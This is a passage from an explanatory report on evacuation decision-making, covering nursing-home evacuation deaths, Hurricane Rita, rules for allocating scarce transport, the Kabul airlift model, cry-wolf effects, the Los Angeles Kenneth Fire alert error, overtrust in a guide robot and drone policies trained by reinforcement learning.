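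The worst result came from combining the actual late warnings with a greater willingness to leave. Deaths during evacuation rose from 39–54 to 83–105 because more people were outside when the water came. Repeating an evacuation order after the time for leaving has passed could therefore kill people, so the agent should tell them to go upstairs instead.

### Deaths among nursing-home residents

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan's government ordered everyone within 20 km to leave. Nursing homes in Minamisoma, outside that zone, also moved all their residents because people feared radiation and supplies were running short. *Mortality Risk amongst Nursing Home Residents Evacuated after the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Nomura, Gilmour and colleagues, 2013) tracks the residents of five homes. Of the 328 residents on the day of the earthquake, 75 died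 within the next 6 to 11 months. The death rate was 2.68 times what it had been before the earthquake.

Three of the homes moved residents about 300 km without government help, to places where they slept on floor mattresses and had no medical supplies for three days. At a fourth home, which had suitable vehicles, government support and its own medical service, the death rate did not rise. Preparation probably helped, but a fifth home with frailer residents also had good vehicles and government support, and its death rate was still 2.37 times its earlier rate after adjustment for age and care needs. Five homes are too few to separate the effect of good preparation from that of healthier residents.

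Nomura and colleagues did not compare evacuees with residents who stayed, so the earthquake itself might have caused some of the increase. *Post-nuclear disaster evacuation and survival amongst elderly people in Fukushima* (2016) made that comparison among 1,215 residents of seven care homes. Evacuation was associated with 1.82 times the death rate of staying (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.70), and the first move with 3.37 times the rate. Living through the disaster had no clear effect by itself.

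Hurricane evacuations have had similar effects. In *To evacuate or shelter in place*, Dosa, Hyer and colleagues (2012) studied 36,389 nursing-home residents exposed to four hurricanes on the US Gulf coast. Homes that evacuate may differ from those that stay, for example by being closer to the sea, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects residents' survival only by affecting whether their home evacuates. They estimated that evacuation caused 2.7 to 5.3 extra deaths within 90 days for every 100 residents moved.

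Staying can also kill nursing home residents. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents After Hurricane Irma* describes a home near Miami that was undamaged by the storm in 2017 but lost its air conditioning. Twelve residents died, many from the heat. Florida then sped up a rule requiring nursing homes to have backup power for cooling.

Murakami, Ono and colleagues (2015), in *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation … Higher than the Radiation Risk?*, measured both dangers in days of life lost. They studied 191 residents and 184 staff at three of the Minamisoma homes, and used homes in a neighbouring city that did not evacuate as a comparison.

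| | Residents' days lost | Staff's days lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Rapid evacuation, as happened** | 11,000 | Not measured |
| **Radiation from waiting 90 days** | 1.7 | 26 |
| **Radiation dose of 20 mSv** | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Radiation dose of 100 mSv** | 530 | 5,300 |

A millisievert (mSv) is a unit of radiation dose, and the government ordered evacuation at 20 mSv a year. About 880 of the 11,000 days of life lost were probably due to the shock of the disaster, since residents who stayed also lost some life. Even so, the residents lost about 19 times as much life by leaving quickly as they would have lost from a dose of 100 mSv.

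Murakami and colleagues did not conclude that the homes had decided wrongly. They could not measure the harm of a later move or of staying in a city short of medicine, and nobody knew in March 2011 whether the reactors would get worse. Their figures show that the interests of residents and staff conflict. Radiation is much more dangerous to the young, so staff have more reason to leave than residents, who cannot stay without them. Asking for older volunteers would ease the conflict, because a dose of 100 mSv shortens the life of a woman of 60 by about eight days and that of a woman of 20 by about 49.

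### The evacuation before Hurricane Rita

Hurricane Rita approached Texas in September 2005, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Early forecasts put Rita's landfall near Galveston, and officials ordered people to leave coastal areas. By then, according to the National Weather Service, residents who left earlier had jammed the roads. Many came from inland districts that the storm surge could not reach. Public Health Watch (2026) describes people from Galveston, who were in much greater danger, stuck behind them.

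If the roads can carry 10,000 people an hour, 100,000 coastal residents can get away in 10 hours. If 200,000 inland residents leave at the same time, the last coastal residents may need 30 hours.

Evacuation trips before Hurricane Rita took 18 to 24 hours on average. The state linked 139 deaths to the hurricane, 73 of them before it reached Texas, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (2015). Ten people died of heat and 23 died in a bus fire. The Texas Tribune's *Charting a Better Exit Strategy for Fragile Populations* reports that the bus was carrying 38 nursing-home residents and had been on the road for more than 14 hours. Baker's *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (2017) attributes over 100 of at least 119 deaths to the evacuation. The National Weather Service counted three direct deaths and at least 49 indirect ones in the Houston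 area.

These totals differ partly because they cover different areas and use different definitions. None has a comparison group, so they may include frail people who would have died that week at home. They also probably leave out evacuees who died weeks later. Estimates of the number of evacuees range from 2.5 to 3.7 million, so a hundred deaths would be about three or four per 100,000, roughly a thousandth of the rate that Dosa and colleagues estimated for nursing-home residents. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the nursing-home study followed people for 90 days, but an agent that uses one average risk of evacuating for everyone will be badly wrong about both groups.

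Forecasters had expected Rita to strike near Galveston as a very powerful hurricane, so the coastal order shouldn't be faulted because the storm turned and hit near the Louisiana border, even if many people would have been safer at home. There is much stronger evidence against letting inland districts leave at the same time. When Hurricane Ike threatened the same coast in 2008, more than 1.5 million people left, journeys averaged six to eight hours, and seven people died before landfall. Texas had improved its traffic plans by then, though tens of thousands of residents also refused to leave, many because they remembered Rita.

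### A higher threshold and an earlier start

Officials often think of moving frail people first. New Orleans, for example, may order a limited evacuation of vulnerable people alone, according to New Orleans RTA's *Hurricane Preparedness*. Whether that is right depends on the decision threshold for frail people, which under the cost-loss rule is the harm from moving them divided by the harm that moving prevents.

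Suppose a river may flood a district that contains a care home with 50 residents and 500 healthy neighbours. If moving the residents kills 4% of them, two die. If being away during a flood would save 20 of them, moving them saves lives on average only when the chance of flooding is above 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. At Hurricane Rita's rate of about four deaths per 100,000 evacuees, moving the neighbours causes 0.02 expected deaths. If a flood would kill five of them at home, their threshold is 0.02 ÷ 5, or 0.4%. At a 3% chance of flooding, the neighbours should leave and the residents should stay.

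The care home also needs more time to evacuate. The flood could arrive in ten hours, and the neighbours can leave in two, so they can watch the forecast for eight hours before deciding. The home needs eight hours to find ambulances and nurses, reserve beds elsewhere and move its residents. It therefore has to decide within two hours, when the forecast is least reliable, even though moving them requires stronger evidence.

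Starting the preparations before deciding on the move solves much of this problem. Booking vehicles and packing medicines harms almost nobody, so the home can start doing so at a 1% chance of flooding. If those tasks take five of the eight hours, the final decision can wait until three hours before the flood. Good preparation may also make the journey safer. If it halves the deaths from moving, the threshold falls to 5%. A generator, food and a dry upper floor would raise the threshold, because they make staying safer. The 2016 Fukushima study recommended that homes be able to shelter their residents at least long enough to prepare the first move properly.

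An agent should therefore give the care home two triggers, a very low one for preparing and a higher one for leaving. With a single trigger for the whole district, it would either move the residents too readily or start arranging their transport too late.

### Five rules for one bus

When there are too few vehicles, someone also has to choose who gets a seat. Suppose a flood is certain, one bus has 20 seats, and it can make only one trip. Four groups of 20 people need it:

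| Group | Chance of getting out without the bus | Chance of dying without the bus | Chance of dying with it | Years of life left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients | 10% | 70% | 40% | 3 |
| Wheelchair users living alone | 0% | 40% | 5% | 20 |
| Riverside residents without cars | 20% | 50% | 0% | 25 |
| Pupils at a school on higher ground | 50% | 30% | 0% | 70 |

The lives saved are the fall in the chance of dying multiplied by 20, and the years saved are that number multiplied by the years each person has left. Five common rules give these results:

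| Rule | Who boards | Lives saved | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest danger first | Hospital patients | 6 | 18 |
| Most lives saved | Riverside residents | 10 | 250 |
| Most years of life saved | Pupils | 6 | 420 |
| Least able to leave alone first | Wheelchair users | 7 | 140 |
| Equal chances | 20 people drawn from all 80 | 7.25 on average | 207 on average |

The rule of taking those in greatest danger first is based on the idea that the worst-off person has the strongest claim to help. The rule is a poor one when evacuation would do little for that person. Eight of the 20 patients would die even with a seat, and the rule saves four fewer people than filling the bus at the riverside.

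The rule of saving the most lives gives every life equal weight. If the 80 people had to choose a rule before learning which group they would be in, this one would reduce each person's risk of death the most, by an average of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 7.5 under the greatest-danger rule. But it can leave the same people behind in every emergency. If a wheelchair took up two seats, the bus would save only 3.5 wheelchair users on average, so the rule would give them even lower priority because the bus was badly designed for them.

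Counting years of life reflects that a child who dies loses more than a 90-year-old does. Many people find that compelling when comparing a child with a very old person, but much less so when comparing people of 40 and 50. The rule also favours groups who already live longer, so it can put disabled and poorer people at a further disadvantage. Murakami and colleagues had a practical reason for counting years, since evacuation kills within weeks and radiation may kill decades later. They gave a day of life the same weight whatever a person's age or health.

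Supporters of first moving the people least able to leave argue that public vehicles exist for those who have no other way out. But people who cannot leave on their own are not necessarily in danger. In the example, some wheelchair users live above the likely water level, while half of the riverside residents will drown without the bus.

A lottery gives everyone the same chance and prevents favouritism by officials. But it leaves out facts that most people would want to count, such as whether a seat will save the person who gets it. It works best within a group whose members have equal claims, for instance if only 15 seats remain for the 20 riverside residents.

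Saving the most lives is the best starting point for an agent, provided it estimates each group's chance of dying properly. That estimate already accounts for people who can't leave on their own, because they are more likely to die without the bus. Officials may still want to give extra weight to people whom earlier planning neglected, and they should set that weight in public before the emergency. The agent should also look for ways to avoid choosing between groups. For example, the wheelchair users' risk of dying may fall from 40% to 10%, without using any bus seats, if neighbours can carry them to an upper floor.

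### Choosing at the gate in Kabul

In August 2021, as the Taliban took over Afghanistan, the United States evacuated nearly 124,000 people through Kabul airport. Marines at the gates had to decide quickly whom to let in. *Prioritizing emergency evacuations under compounding levels of uncertainty* (Einstein, Moss and Kochenderfer, 2022) models this task as a Markov decision process, which is simpler than a POMDP because the agent can see the current state.

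In the model, an aircraft has 500 seats and leaves after 1,200 time steps. At each step a family arrives, and the agent accepts or rejects it. An accepted family has an 80% chance of boarding. The agent scores points for each person it accepts: 100 for a US citizen, 25 for an Afghan eligible for a special visa because of work with the US, 5 for someone with weaker US links and 1 for any other vulnerable Afghan. It loses 500 points for each member of the terrorist group ISIS-K it accepts. The researchers took these values from stated US priorities and discussions with officials, and did not claim they were correct.

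They added uncertainty in three layers. The agent never knows who will arrive next. It may also not know how common each category is in the crowd, in which case it learns from the arrivals. And people may claim a higher category than their true one. The researchers ran each policy on 1,000 simulated crowds:

| Policy | Average score | People accepted | US citizens among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimised:** arrivals uncertain | 12,113 | 630 | 42 |
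| **Optimised:** false claims added | 12,120 | 630 | 42 |
| **Optimised:** crowd unknown | 11,004 | 630 | 40 |
| **Optimised:** all three layers | 9,664 | 630 | 40 |
| Optimised, then citizens only for the last 200 steps | 11,402 | 543 | 42 |
| Citizens and special-visa group only | 11,401 | 567 | 36 |
| Citizens only, then optimised for the last 200 steps | 8,495 | 622 | 51 |
| Citizens only | 5,308 | 78 | 51 |
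| Citizens, special-visa group and people with weaker US links | 4,907 | 628 | 10 |
| Everyone except declared ISIS-K members | 3,097 | 628 | 6 |
| Everyone | 3,097 | 628 | 6 |
| Accept or reject at random | 3,094 | 627 | 5 |

The optimised policy becomes less selective when departure is near and seats are still empty, and more selective when seats run short early. A rule of accepting only citizens and the special-visa group scores 94% as high as the optimised policy and is simple enough for a Marine to remember. But adding the next category cuts the rule's score by more than half, because the aircraft then fills long before most of the citizens arrive. A model like this is therefore most useful before a crisis, when planners can test which simple rule suits the expected crowd. Einstein and colleagues recommend it for training and planning, and advise against using it to make decisions automatically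 at the gate.

The two policies that had to learn the make-up of the crowd did worse. They relied on an approximate calculation, and its errors apparently outweighed the benefit of what they learned.

Allowing for false claims changed the score by only seven points, far less than the margin of error. This is partly because discounting the claims leaves their order unchanged, so the agent accepts almost the same families. In the "citizens only" results, 27 of the 78 people accepted were not citizens, and a citizenship claim was worth an average of 68 points instead of 100. By a similar calculation, a claim to be in the special-visa group was worth roughly 15 points instead of 25. If the false claimants were all people with weaker US links, the order would change only when about nine in ten citizenship claims were false.

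Einstein and colleagues suggest that trusting people's claims can help an evacuation overall, if officials place any value on evacuating people in the lower categories. The simulations support this only for a fixed rate of lying. In a real crowd, word would spread that a false claim had worked, and more people would make it. The model's penalty for admitting an attacker may also be too low. Letting in one ISIS-K member counts as no worse than turning away five citizens, though a bomber on a full aircraft could kill 500 people.

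The optimised policy accepts about nine fewer citizens and 560 more Afghans than a citizens-only policy. Officials who object to this result disagree with the points assigned to each group. A "citizens only" order also implies a set of values, because it is the best policy only if accepting anyone else has almost no value or negative value. Writing the values down at least lets people debate them before evacuees reach the gate.

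### People missing from the data

An agent can apply a priority rule only to people it has data on. Suppose it must send its buses to one of two districts, each with 1,000 residents. In the northern district, everyone has access to a car, but 5% will fail to get out. In the southern district, 300 people have no car, and half of them will find a lift. The agent's records omit 100 of the southern residents and assume that every household has a car.

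| | People the agent expects to be left behind | People who would really be left behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Northern district** | 50 | 50 |
| **Southern district** | 45 | 185 |

The agent sends the buses north. Collecting more of the same data will not correct the ranking, because people without cars are also more likely to be missing from the records. Learning from past evacuations can make the ranking worse if the agent measures need by calls, app use or phone movements. People without phones produce none of these signals, so the agent may assume they are safe, just as it might when a burnt sensor stops reporting.

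Silva and colleagues' Ahr Valley simulation put the average number of indoor deaths in the town of Sinzig at zero, but 15 people died indoors there. Twelve of them lived in a care residence and could not leave without help. The simulation spread the population across buildings according to their size and used US census figures for how many people have difficulty moving, so it could not represent a single building full of people who needed carrying. Incorrect warning times for Sinzig may also have contributed to the error.

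An agent can also have a complete list of people but lack the information needed to rank them. In 2020, Stanford Hospital used an algorithm to decide which employees would get the COVID-19 vaccine first. Einstein and colleagues recount that it favoured older staff and so ranked young resident doctors too low, although the residents worked more closely with infected patients.

*Planning Considerations* warns that official messages may never reach homeless people, many of whom have no television, radio or internet access. It also tells planners to include people who need help and evacuees passing through from elsewhere when they calculate clearance times. When an agent has no information about a household, it can follow this advice by using the district's census rate of car ownership instead of assuming the household has a car. It should also ask people who know the area, such as local fire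 captains.

New Orleans reduces its dependence on records by marking 17 pick-up points with 14-foot statues. Five of the points are specifically for older people. Anyone who can reach a pick-up point can get a ride without being in a database, but people who can't leave their homes still need someone to know they are there.

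## Giving the order so that people follow it

Once officials know whom to move, they still have to get those people to leave. Pre-movement time runs from the start of an emergency until people set off. It includes the time needed to detect the danger, decide what to do and send the alert, and the time people then take to react.

Alerts can take minutes to reach people. *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (Firehouse, 2025) reports that, after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, an executive of Genasys, which supplies the county's alert software, said alerts had taken 5½ minutes on average to reach phones and 14 minutes at worst. People then take even longer to check the message and get ready. If the town of 4,000 could cut half an hour from the total delay, officials could let a fire moving at 2 km an hour come a kilometre closer before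 giving the order. They would gain less if the road out was already full, because people who left sooner would only join the queue sooner.

### What people do before they leave

On 1 February 2005, television and radio stations in Connecticut told residents to evacuate the entire state because an official had entered the wrong code for a test. About 11% of residents received the message during the broadcast, and 63% of them felt little or no concern. The most common response was to change the channel to see whether other stations had the same news. Only 1% tried to leave the state. People explained that the message named no threat and no area smaller than Connecticut, and that they could see nothing unusual. They were right to check, but people also check when the danger is real.

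Lindell and Perry (2012), in *The Protective Action Decision Model*, set out the steps between a warning and a response. People first have to receive the warning, pay attention to it and understand it. Before a tornado struck Saragosa, Texas, warnings on an English-language radio station missed residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. People then try to answer five questions, and a good message answers them all:

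| What people ask | What the message should give |
|---|---|
| Is the threat real? | The sender and the hazard |
| Do I need to protect myself? | The streets in danger and what could happen there |
| What can I do? | The protective action, such as leaving or going upstairs |
| What is the best way to do it? | A route, a destination and help for people without cars |
| Do I have to do it now? | When to leave, and when the sender wrote the message |

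People may leave without answers to any of these questions if they completely trust the source. Otherwise, they look for each missing answer, usually from a different source, and may still be looking when the hazard arrives. Lindell and Perry note that panic is rare and that people respond badly more often because they lack information than because they reason poorly.

Households also have to pack, secure the house and collect relatives. If checking the news takes 20 minutes and packing takes 40, a couple who divide the work may be ready in 40 minutes, while someone living alone may need an hour. Families seldom leave until they are together or have agreed where to meet. An order given on a school day should therefore include where the school is taking its pupils, or many parents will drive towards the fire to fetch their children.

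People who think they have time to spare tend to spend it on seeking information and protecting property. An accurate forecast that the fire will arrive at 5 p.m. could therefore delay them, so the message should also tell them when to go. The invented message below answers all five questions in under 300 characters:

> Hale County Fire, Tue 2:40 pm: Wildfire could reach homes north of Pine St by 5 pm and kill anyone there. If you are north of Pine St, LEAVE NOW. Drive south on Mill Rd to the high school. Ridge Rd is closed. If you have no car, call 555-0100. If you are south of Pine St, you do not need to leave.

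US wireless alerts allow either 90 or 360 characters, so this message would fit only the longer format. A 90-character version should keep the place, the hazard and the instruction to leave.

How an order is delivered also affects how soon people move. In one experiment in a British underground station, researchers tested a bell alone, then combinations of a bell, staff instructions and public announcements. Passengers usually moved sooner when the call to leave was more forceful and more staff took part. So even an agent that can send text messages should ask for sirens, announcements and in-person warnings at the door.

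### A game between an authority and the public

Even a clear message may fail if people think the authority gives orders too readily. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model this as a game. The authority sees a signal, such as a detector reading, that is right with probability τ. It then decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees only the order and decides whether to obey. Ordering is worthwhile for the authority when

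γ ≥ (r·w + c) ÷ (r(1 − p)d)

The symbols are:

- γ, the authority's belief that the danger is real, after seeing the signal
- r, the probability that the evacuee obeys the order
- w, the cost to the authority if the evacuee leaves, such as lost work
- c, the cost of giving the order, which the authority pays even if nobody obeys
- p, the probability that the danger harms the evacuee despite leaving
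- d, the loss, as the authority values it, if the danger harms the evacuee

The condition compares the expected loss an order prevents, γr(1 − p)d, with the order's cost, rw + c. If c, the cost of giving the order, is zero, r cancels and the basic cost-loss threshold remains. Otherwise, lower compliance raises the threshold, because the authority incurs the same c for an order that moves fewer people.

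In the town with the 3% threshold, w is 0.3 deaths and d is ten. Suppose that giving an order also causes 0.1 expected deaths by taking ambulances and crews away from other emergencies, and that everyone who leaves survives the fire. If r is the share of residents who obey, the threshold becomes:

| Residents who obey | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 13% |

An official who expects to be ignored therefore has a reason to wait, although it may be better to find out why people ignore orders. If the message was vague, rewriting it would raise r and lower the threshold again.

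Evacuees have their own threshold for leaving, which depends on how much of a burden leaving would be. If the burden is much greater for them than for the authority, the authority may want them to leave even after a reassuring signal. But if it orders evacuation whatever the signal, people learn nothing from an order, and those who would not have left without one will stay.

In a worked example, Rigos and colleagues set the prior probability of danger at 0.05% and p at 1%, and value the loss from harm at $1.5 million for both the authority and the evacuee. An evacuation costs the authority $100 a person and the evacuee $200, and giving the order costs $20 a person. They report that everyone obeys when the detector is 70% or 90% accurate, but that people obey only some of the time at 80%. The 80% result is an error. With these figures, their formula for the probability that the authority gives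 an order yields about 39, but a probability cannot exceed 1. An evacuee who loses only $200 by leaving should leave whenever the probability of danger exceeds 0.013%. The prior of 0.05% is already above that threshold, so people would obey even an authority that always ordered them out.

The cry-wolf effect does appear if leaving costs the evacuee more. At $1,500, for example, people want to leave only if the danger exceeds about 0.1%, and the model gives these results:

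| Detector accuracy | Orders after a danger signal | Orders after a reassuring signal | Chance that people obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Always | 8% of the time | 9% |
| 80% | Always | 28% of the time | 23% |
| 90% | Always | Never | 100% |

At 90% accuracy, a reassuring signal cuts the probability of danger to about 0.006%, which is too low for the authority to want an evacuation. People know this, so they can infer that every order follows a danger signal. After a danger signal, the probability of danger is about 0.45%, well above their threshold.

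This is why Rigos and colleagues recommend spending money on better detection. They note that making orders more expensive for the authority would also make them more credible, but would be wasteful. In the 80% case, the cost of an order would have to rise from $20 to about $86 a person. A cheaper solution would be to publish a rule that orders follow only danger signals, and keep to it. An order would then mean a 0.2% chance of danger, which is enough for people to leave. An agent with a fixed, public threshold might keep to the rule more easily than an official under pressure, provided nobody quietly changed the threshold.

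Rigos and colleagues also favour announcing drills in advance. Their equations do not include drills, but the same reasoning applies. At 90% accuracy, if the authority held four unannounced drills for every order that followed a danger signal, the chance that an order was about real danger would fall from 0.45% to 0.09%, and people would stay. Unannounced drills can still be useful for learning how people behave.

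The game is a simplification in which nobody smells smoke, copies a neighbour or leaves without an order, and evacuees know exactly how accurate the detector is. It also describes a single decision in which people already understand the authority's habits, so it cannot predict how much one false alarm will change what they do next time. Observation is needed to estimate that effect.

### Evidence for and against a cry-wolf effect

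About three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, even after allowing for the tornadoes' strength and frequency and the length of the warning. The study measured casualties, the outcome that matters most, but not whether people had ignored the warnings.

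Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a severe storm about what they had done. The odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower in a county with a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher. If 60% of people would otherwise have acted, about 55% would act at the higher ratio. The effect on taking shelter was larger.

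Yet people hardly knew their county's false-alarm ratio. When asked to rate how often false alarms happened in their area on a scale from 1 to 10, about 65% answered 1 or 2, though the ratio was above 50% in most areas. Their answers did not predict what they did. People may react to experiences they wouldn't call false alarms, or counties with high ratios may differ in other ways, such as having weaker storms that look less threatening.

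*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people said they had acted. Residents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, when the average in their counties was about 87%. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to say they had acted. This may be because people who take shelter pay more attention to whether a tornado comes, and so remember more false alarms.

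Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Lim and colleagues asked people to recall past warnings, while Trainor and colleagues asked about a recent storm, which people should remember better. The county ratios are also unreliable where there were few warnings. The counties in the 2019 surveys averaged about 13 warnings in five years, and for about 30% of participants every warning had been false. If 80% of a county's warnings are false in the long run, three warnings will all be false about half the time. This chance variation makes a real effect harder to detect. The south-eastern surveys also included mobile-home residents, whom the earlier survey left out, and covered a region where nearly every county had a high ratio.

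Results are also mixed for other hazards and methods. Trainor and colleagues cite studies of hurricanes and floods that found no cry-wolf effect. In one experiment that Lim and colleagues review, people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the danger was. In another, lowering the false alarm ratio of winter weather warnings made no significant difference to compliance. These results are compatible if people notice when an alarm is nearly always wrong but not when its false alarm ratio falls from, say, 75% to 65%.

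After a false alarm, 58% of respondents in the south-eastern surveys said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, but 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. False alarms might therefore lengthen pre-movement time even if they do not reduce the number of people who eventually leave. Researchers would not detect this delay if they asked only whether people acted.

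The evidence suggests that false alarms modestly reduce compliance in some places, and an agent can calculate how much this should change its threshold. In the town's 1,000 occasions, 7.5% of orders given at the 3% threshold were correct. Suppose each false alarm makes 1% of residents ignore the next order. Their staying would cause 0.0075 expected deaths from the danger and prevent 0.003 on the road, so the threshold would hardly move. How long the effect lasts matters more than how strongly people react at first. If it lasted for the next 20 orders, the threshold would rise to about 3.9%.

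Raising the threshold can also reduce trust. US forecasters now require stronger evidence before they warn of a tornado, which has reduced false alarms but made them miss more tornadoes and give less notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons sees merit in the change. But Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and others in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms reduced people's trust in the National Weather Service and their intention to respond.

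Explaining a false alarm afterwards may protect trust without causing more misses. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies to be open about errors, because this can reduce scepticism. Trainor and colleagues found that many people distinguish justified warnings from unjustified ones, yet forecasters had no official way to tell the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. An agent could send a short message such as "The fire turned north at 4 p.m. When we ordered you to leave, it had a one-in-five chance of reaching you."

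### The Kenneth Fire alert

A false alarm can also come from sending a correct warning to the wrong people. At 3:56 p.m. on 9 January 2025, two days after the Palisades and Eaton fires began, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near the Kenneth Fire, in the San Fernando Valley, but it went to phones across the county, which has nearly 10 million residents.

County staff had drawn the right area on the map, but the boundary was missing when the alert reached IPAWS, the federal system that passes alerts to mobile networks. The software displayed no warning that the boundary was missing and sent the alert to the whole county. Staff cancelled it after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025).

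Garcia's report attributes the error to a software failure. Genasys disputes this and blames a local network disruption that kept the boundary from registering in one channel. Neither Genasys nor the county has been able to reproduce the error. In March 2025, before the report came out, the head of Genasys said he did not know whether the company's software was at fault. Even if a network fault caused the boundary to be lost, the software still sent the alert to the whole county. Networks often fail in disasters, so alert software has to handle incomplete transfers.

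Any of these automatic checks could have caught the error before the alert went out:

- Confirm that the alert contains a boundary, and never treat a missing one as an instruction to alert everyone.
- Read the boundary back from the federal system and compare it with the area that staff drew.
- Compare the areas in different channels. Genasys says that every other channel had the right one.
- Estimate how many people will receive the alert. If staff expect to reach 20,000 and the estimate is 10 million, the software should stop.

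Genasys says it added checks across channels within 48 hours. In reply to questions from members of Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) described another new safeguard, a prompt that warns staff when an alert is about to go county-wide. A prompt is useful only if someone reads it, so an agent that sends alerts by itself needs a firm rule instead. The rule also has to cover what happens after the software blocks an alert, because people near the fire still need to be warned. The software could retry the transfer immediately, use the other channels in the meantime, and call a person if the second attempt fails.

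These checks need not slow the alert much, because a computer can compare two boundaries in less than a second. Genasys says its software cut the average time between an evacuation request and the alert from 40–60 minutes in earlier fires to six minutes. That this probably saved hundreds of lives is the company's own estimate, but a gain of that size would be worth keeping.

Better wording would have limited the harm once the alert was out. The message referred to "your area", which every recipient could take to mean their own street. Garcia's report suggested naming Calabasas and Agoura Hills instead (Long Beach Post, 2025). The message linked to a website with a map, but people had to scroll down, switch on the map and zoom in to find their neighbourhood. Many could not open the page at all, probably because so many others were trying, according to Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire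 Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic*. When millions of people receive an alert by mistake, they will try to check it at the same time, so the text itself has to contain enough detail for them to see that it doesn't apply to them.

Cancelling the alert stopped it from going to more phones, but people who had already read it had to wait for the correction to learn that they were safe. Twenty minutes is much shorter than the 108 minutes Ontario took to correct a false nuclear alert in 2020 (Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, 2025), but it is long enough for a household to pack and leave. An agency could write a correction in advance, with blanks for the place and time, and send it as soon as it cancels an alert.

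Over the following days, some phones received old alerts again. The county first said that mobile equipment had stored the messages and sent them when its power returned. Garcia's report pointed to overloaded networks, long alert durations and the lack of unique message identifiers. The county has since added the date and time to its message templates so people can recognise an old alert. Its independent review of the January fires did not examine the Kenneth Fire error, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, although Garcia's report had suggested that the reviewers look into the cause.

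### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also trust guidance too much. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot labelled as an emergency guide lead volunteers one at a time to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot pointed them towards an unfamiliar exit at the back of the building. All 26, including those who had just seen the robot get lost, followed it instead of leaving through the marked door they had used to enter.

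In smaller follow-up trials, some people followed the robot even though a researcher had told them it was broken. When it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most did not leave the way they had come in.

The volunteers may have assumed that a university would not put them in real danger, so the result probably overstates how many people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire. A later experiment by some of the same researchers, published in 2017, gave a different result. People found their way through a virtual maze and could choose to use a robot guide. After the robot performed badly, their stated trust in it fell by about half, and those who trusted it less were less likely to use it again. Someone who has to get out of a smoky corridor has less time to think about the robot's record than someone at a computer, and may follow the first clear instruction.

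The smoke may also explain why the robot's earlier mistake did so little harm to its authority. Someone who receives a text message about a distant fire has to decide whether the danger is real, and past false alarms give them a reason to doubt it. In the corridor, the smoke and the alarm had already convinced people of the danger, but they still needed to know where to go, and the robot showed them.

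A guide robot therefore cannot rely on evacuees to notice its mistakes, just as an alert system cannot rely on officials to catch all its errors. If the robot loses track of its position or finds its route blocked, it should stop giving directions, tell people that it cannot guide them, and point out the nearest marked exit if it can still identify one. Just stopping may not be enough, because some people will stand beside the robot and wait.

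## How learned policies and language-model agents perform in tests

People can write a threshold or a trigger line for evacuation and check it. Engineers can also train software to find a policy through practice, or let a language model decide. Learned policies and language models can do well in familiar conditions, but they often do much worse when the fire starts somewhere else or the task gets longer.

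### Training a policy in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives points for the results and gradually changes its policy to earn more. *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments* (Mendoza, Kalanther and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to train two drones to find one person in a burning district and lead them to safety. One drone flies high and sees a wide area, while the other flies low and is the only one that can reach the person. Neither drone knows at first where the person is, so the researchers treated the task as a POMDP, the model of repeated choice with a hidden state.

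At each step, a neural network takes in what both drones have seen so far and assigns a probability to each possible move. The drones earn points for seeing the person and getting closer, and the most points for reaching them. After a batch of 1,024 steps, the training program compares the points that followed each move with a second network's prediction. It makes the moves that did better than predicted more likely and the others less likely, then runs another batch.

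A few lucky runs could push the policy too far, so the training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits each change. It adjusts the network to raise the average of

min( ξA, clip(ξ, 0.8, 1.2) × A )

Here ξ is the new probability of a move divided by the old one, and A is how much better the move did than predicted. The clip function replaces any ξ below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ξ above 1.2 with 1.2. If a good move had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% on the same batch does not increase the formula's value any further.

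In training, the fire could start in four places, and the person's start and destination came from 40 pairs. Under these conditions, the drones reached the person in 71% of runs. This fell to 66% when the researchers shifted the person, the safe zone and the fire by up to five grid squares, and to just over 40% when these could be anywhere on the map. In that last test, for the people they reached, the drones removed more than 70% of the delay that panic would have caused. They didn't help the others, so the average reduction across all runs was probably nearer 30%. The simulation assumes that anyone a drone reaches will follow it by the shortest route.

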